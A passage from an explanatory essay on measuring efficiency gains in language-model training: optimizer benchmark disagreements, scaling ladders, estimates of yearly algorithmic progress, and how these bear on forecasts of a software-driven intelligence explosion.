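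A second large comparison, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025), produced a different ranking. It covered about 2,900 trained models with up to 720 million parameters. At the largest size, AdEMAMix and MARS, which is designed to reduce noise in the updates, clearly beat Muon and similar methods. Wen and colleagues, who did not include AdEMAMix, found that Muon beat MARS.

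Wen and colleagues think the disagreement comes largely from batch size. For the smallest models, they used batches of at least 400,000 tokens, while the most thoroughly tuned runs in the other study used about 100,000 or fewer. Small batches give noisier gradients, which favors optimizers that average out the noise. For larger models, the two studies used more similar batch sizes, but Wen and colleagues used higher learning rates and tuned Muon's learning rates separately for different parts of the model.

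The two studies also disagree about SOAP, another optimizer that works on whole matrices. Its advantage over AdamW grew with longer training in one study, but AdamW eventually overtook it in the other. Semenov and colleagues mostly tuned on shorter runs and kept those settings for longer ones, which may partly explain the disagreement.

Results for diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, are just as mixed. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) compared seven optimizers on models that generate text, images or molecules. No rival beat a carefully tuned AdamW on one text dataset and one set of face images, but Muon and a variant of MARS were well ahead on another text dataset.

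Researchers also dispute whether the gain shrinks with model size. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that a language model's loss falls very slowly as compute grows. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the training compute, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to about a 40% difference in compute (0.02/0.05 = 0.4). Slightly wrong hyperparameters can therefore hide a 1.4x gain.

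Qiu and colleagues worked out how each optimizer's learning rate and weight decay should change with model size. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo kept a gain of about 1.4x over AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When the settings stayed the same at every size, the gain quickly disappeared. Wen and colleagues had checked their extrapolated settings for AdamW with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters. If their settings for Muon were further from the best, Muon's gain would have looked too small. But Qiu and colleagues trained on only about 20 tokens per parameter and did not count the optimizers' own computation.

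A follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), also suggests that the decline is avoidable. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with ordinary weight decay again gained about 10%. A variant that keeps the overall magnitude of each parameter matrix fixed gained 20–30%, and its lead grew with longer training. The drop to 1.1x seems to depend at least partly on Muon's configuration, though all of these comparisons used models far smaller than the largest ones.

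### Testing each change at several sizes

A company preparing a large training run can't test every idea at full size. For Beam, Reflection AI used a *scaling ladder*, a series of smaller models with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters. It tested every proposed change to the pretraining recipe on this ladder, including changes to data and number formats. Within each test, all models trained on the same number of tokens per active parameter.

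Reflection AI first fitted a curve to the baseline's results,

L(C) = aCᵇ + c,

where L is the loss, C the training compute in FLOPs, and c the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The exponent b is negative, so the loss falls as compute grows. If a changed recipe reaches loss L with compute C, its compute efficiency is

CE = C′ / C, with C′ = ((L − c) / a)^(1/b),

where C′ is the compute the baseline would need for the same loss. If the changed recipe uses 10²¹ FLOPs and the baseline would need 1.2 × 10²¹, then CE is 1.2.

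Reflection AI treated differences of 5% or less as noise, and learned little from models with fewer than 0.5 billion active parameters. It accepted a change only if the gain held across the ladder without making training unstable or lowering test results. Periodically, it combined many changes and trained the next larger model with all of them. If the result met expectations, the combination became the new baseline. Testing the changes together follows the survey's sixth rule, since it reveals changes that work alone but not in combination.

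The ladder also had to account for repeated data. Beam's final run went through some datasets many times, but a small model trained on fewer tokens might see each document only once, which would make a small dataset look better than it is. Reflection AI therefore reduced the available data in proportion to the training tokens, so that each small model repeated its data about as often as the final model would.

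Compute efficiency counts FLOPs rather than time. Reflection AI also still had to extrapolate from its ladder of smaller models, because the largest has 6 billion active parameters and the final model has 23.4 billion. At the same number of tokens per parameter, the 6-billion model needs only about a fifteenth of the final model's compute.

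## What the survey implies for estimates of algorithmic progress

Bartoldson and colleagues compare training recipes but do not estimate how fast recipes improve from year to year. AI forecasters need that rate, which they call *algorithmic progress*. It is the fall over time in the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance, usually given as a factor per year. At 3x a year, a result that takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOPs today will take 3 × 10²⁴ in a year and 10²⁴ in two years.

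Three recent papers estimate or use yearly rates of algorithmic progress without citing the survey: *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho, Denain and colleagues, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), by Tadepalli. The survey's rules are still relevant to them, because a yearly rate comes from comparing old recipes with new ones, and that comparison can go wrong in the ways the rules address.

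### How forecasters use and infer the rate

Forecasters multiply a model's training compute by the efficiency gained since some reference date:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain.

If a recipe is ten times as efficient as the reference recipe, a model trained with it on 10²⁵ FLOPs has an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOPs. Reflection AI calculated this efficiency gain, also called the *compute-equivalent gain*, when it tested changes for Beam.

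Differences in the rate of efficiency improvement compound quickly. Tadepalli uses 4.5x a year for the growth of training compute in the largest models. If efficiency improves 3x a year, effective compute grows 13.5x a year, or about 2,500x in three years. If efficiency improves 10x a year, effective compute grows about 91,000x in three years.

Nobody retrains every year's best training recipe at every scale, so forecasters infer the rate of algorithmic progress from the training compute, test scores and release dates of past models. The simplest method is to draw lines on a graph. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× Per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies this method to models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, and the slope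 gives the yearly rate. The median slope was 16x a year, and an average with subjective weights was 60x.

Trend lines used to estimate algorithmic progress often rest on a handful of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. As Epoch AI points out, a line through those two models implies progress by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, per year.

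The alternative is to fit an equation. Ho and colleagues combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models, and assumed that

score = k ln F + b,

where F is the training compute, k is the effect of compute on the score, and b is the quality of the recipe. They estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models in a family share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 a year. The result depends heavily on the choice of family. LLaMA 2 alone gives 4x a year and LLaMA 3.1 alone gives 20x.

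The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated algorithmic progress at about 3x a year for *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. In a February 2026 post for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, who led that study and the 2025 one, gave a best guess of 10x a year when later training stages are included.

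| Estimate | Central figure per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 3x | 1.5–64x (95%, with updated data) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6x | 1–50x across model families |
| MIRI, 2025 | 16–60x; 20x expected for the next year | 2–200x (80%, for the expectation) |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | 10x | 2–50x (80%) |

### Separate gains do not multiply

One way to check an inferred rate is to test each innovation separately and multiply the gains. The survey's sixth rule is to account for the other methods already in a recipe, which suggests that the product will be wrong. Gundlach and colleagues measured the size of the error. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with its predecessor, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Normalizing activations before each block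 instead of after it gave a gain of 1.87x. Rotary encoding, a newer way to represent the order of the tokens, gave 1.44x.

Four changes made since the original transformer had separate gains that multiplied to 3.55x, but using all four together gave only 1.33x. The researchers also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. In that comparison, the separate gains multiplied to 21.7x, but the measured gain was 7.9x.

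Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall by comparing a recipe to a car. A Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than in a Model T, because the other parts don't fit it. Similarly, removing one component from a modern recipe leaves the rest poorly matched, which exaggerates that component's value. The size of the shortfall is uncertain. Lines fitted to models of several sizes gave combined gains of 1.33x and 7.9x, while individual training runs gave 2.7x and 5.9x, both still below the products.

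### One invention can look like years of progress

A single number describes an improvement only if the gain is the same at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues therefore define the gain as a function f(C), such that the new recipe with compute C/f(C) matches the old recipe with compute C. If f varies with C, the change is a *scale-dependent improvement*.

Suppose that the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove, falls as C^(−0.05) under the old recipe and as C^(−0.06) under the new one. Let C* be the compute at which the two recipes tie. For the new recipe to match the old one at compute C, it needs compute C′ such that

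(C′/C*)^(−0.06) = (C/C*)^(−0.05), so C′/C* = (C/C*)^(5/6).

The gain is then

f(C) = C/C′ = (C/C*)^(1/6).

The new recipe is 10 times as efficient as the old one at 10⁶ times C* and 100 times as efficient at 10¹² times C*, even if nobody invents anything in between.

Frontier developers train with the new recipe, whose gain as a function of its own compute is (C′/C*)^(1/5). If they increase that compute 4.5x a year, the gain over the old recipe grows by 35% a year. A forecaster who assumes that gains don't depend on scale would record this as steady algorithmic progress, even though progress measured against the new recipe would be zero.

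Gundlach and colleagues give a realistic version of this example, using a series of ever larger transformers with a mixture of experts, the design that Switch Transformers and Beam use. The efficiency gain of these models over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their gain over ordinary transformers stays at about 2x. The choice of baseline therefore matters as much for a yearly rate as for a single speedup.

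Their experiments suggest that much of the measured progress of the 2010s and early 2020s arose in this way. In models of up to 29 million parameters, the reducible loss fell as C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and as C^(−0.093) for modern transformers. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, their figure for 2023 training budgets, the total gain over LSTMs is 3,360x, or about 2.1x a year from 2012 to 2023. It has three parts:

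- The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributes 352x.
- A better split of compute between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, contributes 3.7x. This assumes that developers had followed the earlier advice to put more of the compute into model size, which is unclear for many models.
- Changes whose gain does not depend on scale contribute 2.6x, or about 9% a year.

With a budget of 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the total efficiency gain may have been only about 20x. If so, a small laboratory benefited far less from a decade of research than a large company did.

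These figures come from the paper's latest revision and have changed between versions. Tadepalli quotes a total of 6,930x from an earlier one, and Epoch AI quotes over 20,000x, for a budget of 10²³ FLOPs.

Anson Ho objects mainly to how far the results are extrapolated. The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOPs, about five orders of magnitude below the 2023 budget, and the scale dependence might differ at larger scales. Small errors matter over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x, even with the curve held fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOPs. Their fitted curves for LSTMs and early transformers also imply a gain of about 1,400x if the transformer receives the 2023 budget, but only about 230x if the LSTM does.

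The old baseline may also be too weak. Gundlach and colleagues found little research on how to scale LSTMs, and they acknowledge that better hyperparameters could narrow the gap. Weak baselines inflated many published optimizer speedups in the same way. Gains can also shrink with scale instead of growing, as Wen and colleagues found when they tested optimizers on larger models.

An earlier set of experiments supports the distinction between the two kinds of improvement, though also at small scale. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) reports that three changes that help at any size gave a combined 3.5x gain on a model of 165 million parameters. In the literature Josephson's team reviewed, the estimated gain from the transformer itself was 10–50x at large scale.

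### FLOPs mislead less here than in the survey's tests

Most of these rates are based on FLOPs, although Blalock's timings showed that a network with fewer FLOPs can take longer to run. Recent evidence suggests that FLOP-based rates miss little of the savings, though they would have missed much if developers had saved time mainly by using their hardware better.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest, begun in 2024, to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Entrants may change the recipe or the code, and every record comes with a log. The estimated FLOPs used for each record have fallen almost in proportion to the training times. Improvements that did not reduce FLOPs account for a speedup of only about 1.1x over the whole contest.

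But the contest's starting code was already fast, so entrants had little to gain from better software. Earlier software gains were probably larger. Training the largest version of GPT-2 cost roughly $43,000–50,000 in 2019 and $672 in a 2024 replication. Cheaper hardware explains about 10x of that fall and fewer FLOPs about 3x, which leaves a little over 2x for better use of the hardware. These estimates are so rough that the last factor could be negligible or several times larger.

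*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) points out that gains of this kind are also limited, because a chip cannot run at more than 100% of its peak rate. Beam's pretraining ran at 21%, so even perfect code would have made it less than five times as fast. The essay also warns of double counting. If a company buys more chips, loses efficiency because they have to communicate, and then restores it with better code, it ends up with more compute at the old efficiency. Counting the chips as compute growth and the better code as algorithmic progress counts part of that gain twice.

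Estimates of algorithmic progress can also inadvertently include software gains. One of the three changes behind Josephson's 3.5x is FlashAttention, which changes the code rather than the training recipe.

### What else the inferred rates contain

Adding up published speedups would not give a better estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress, because many of them shrank or disappeared when Kaddour and colleagues or Wen and colleagues compared them with a well-tuned baseline. Rates inferred from finished models avoid this problem because they are based on the scores the models reached. But they count as algorithmic progress anything that lets a newer model do more with the same compute.

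Better data may be the largest part of algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge makes this argument in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), but also notes signs that architectures and optimizers have recently begun to contribute more. Developers have moved from lightly filtered web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, and they pay experts to write additional text.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, compares model recipes from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model, and datasets from OpenWebText (2019) to UltraFineWeb (2025). Patel and Han found that data accounted for most of the improvement, but they call it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less.

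Nanochat, a training program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 for $73, about 600 times less than it cost in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes a rough guess at the factors behind this 600x reduction: 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from optimized code and 8x from better data. The data factor depends on the test. Nanochat trains its model on educational web pages, which should help most with questions about knowledge and reasoning, and the comparison used such questions. Gundlach and colleagues note that most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency.

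By the survey's definition, choosing better data is a change of recipe, so these gains count as algorithmic speedups. *Distillation*, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, is harder to justify as a saving. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with about 3% of its training compute, a 33x gain if BERT's own training is left out. But DistilBERT was trained on BERT's outputs, and training both models took about 103% of BERT's compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to catch up with an existing model, but not the compute needed to train the first model at a new level. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate for this reason.

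Differences between developers can also be mistaken for progress over time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyzed 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. Progress shared by all developers reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5 a year. Some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. Even after accounting for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

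A trend line through the most efficient model of each period can rise because an unusually efficient developer released a small model. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the 2024 estimate could also be substantially too high or too low because its equations assume that all developers use equally good training recipes.

### Why the uncertainty matters

The rate of efficiency progress is central to the debate about a *software-driven intelligence explosion*, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with no growth in computing hardware or human staff. This could happen if AI systems improved AI software, and the better software then did still more research. In the model Tadepalli published in October 2026, it requires AI to become able to do a growing share of research tasks and to produce more research per unit of compute on the tasks it can already do.

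The second condition is harder to meet. Each doubling of cumulative research effort must at least double efficiency, or progress slows. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year (about 2.5x annually) and research staff at 0.86. The ratio of these rates is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from ranges based on the published evidence. An explosion followed in 49% of them, a figure Tadepalli says is not the probability that one will occur. Uncertainty about efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, and learning the values of all the other inputs would have removed only 24%. No explosion occurred in the fifth of the draws with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85% of the draws in the fastest fifth led to one.

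The efficiency in this model is mainly in running AI systems rather than training them. Half the weight in the 0.92 comes from the falling price of using models, and three estimates of training efficiency share the other half. Two of these show how much scale dependence matters. The 2024 estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues corresponds to 0.99 a year and would meet the condition on its own, while the part of Gundlach and colleagues' estimate that does not depend on scale corresponds to 0.09 and would fall far short. Their latest revision leaves that part unchanged at 2.6x. The smaller figure may be more relevant to training, because an explosion with fixed hardware could not draw on gains that appear only as training compute grows. Tadepalli's model leaves out this constraint and the compute researchers need for experiments.

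Better data would have to come from the companies that train the largest models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside these companies among the biggest unknowns. It asks them to publish the training compute of models released since 2024, for which outside estimates are uncertain.
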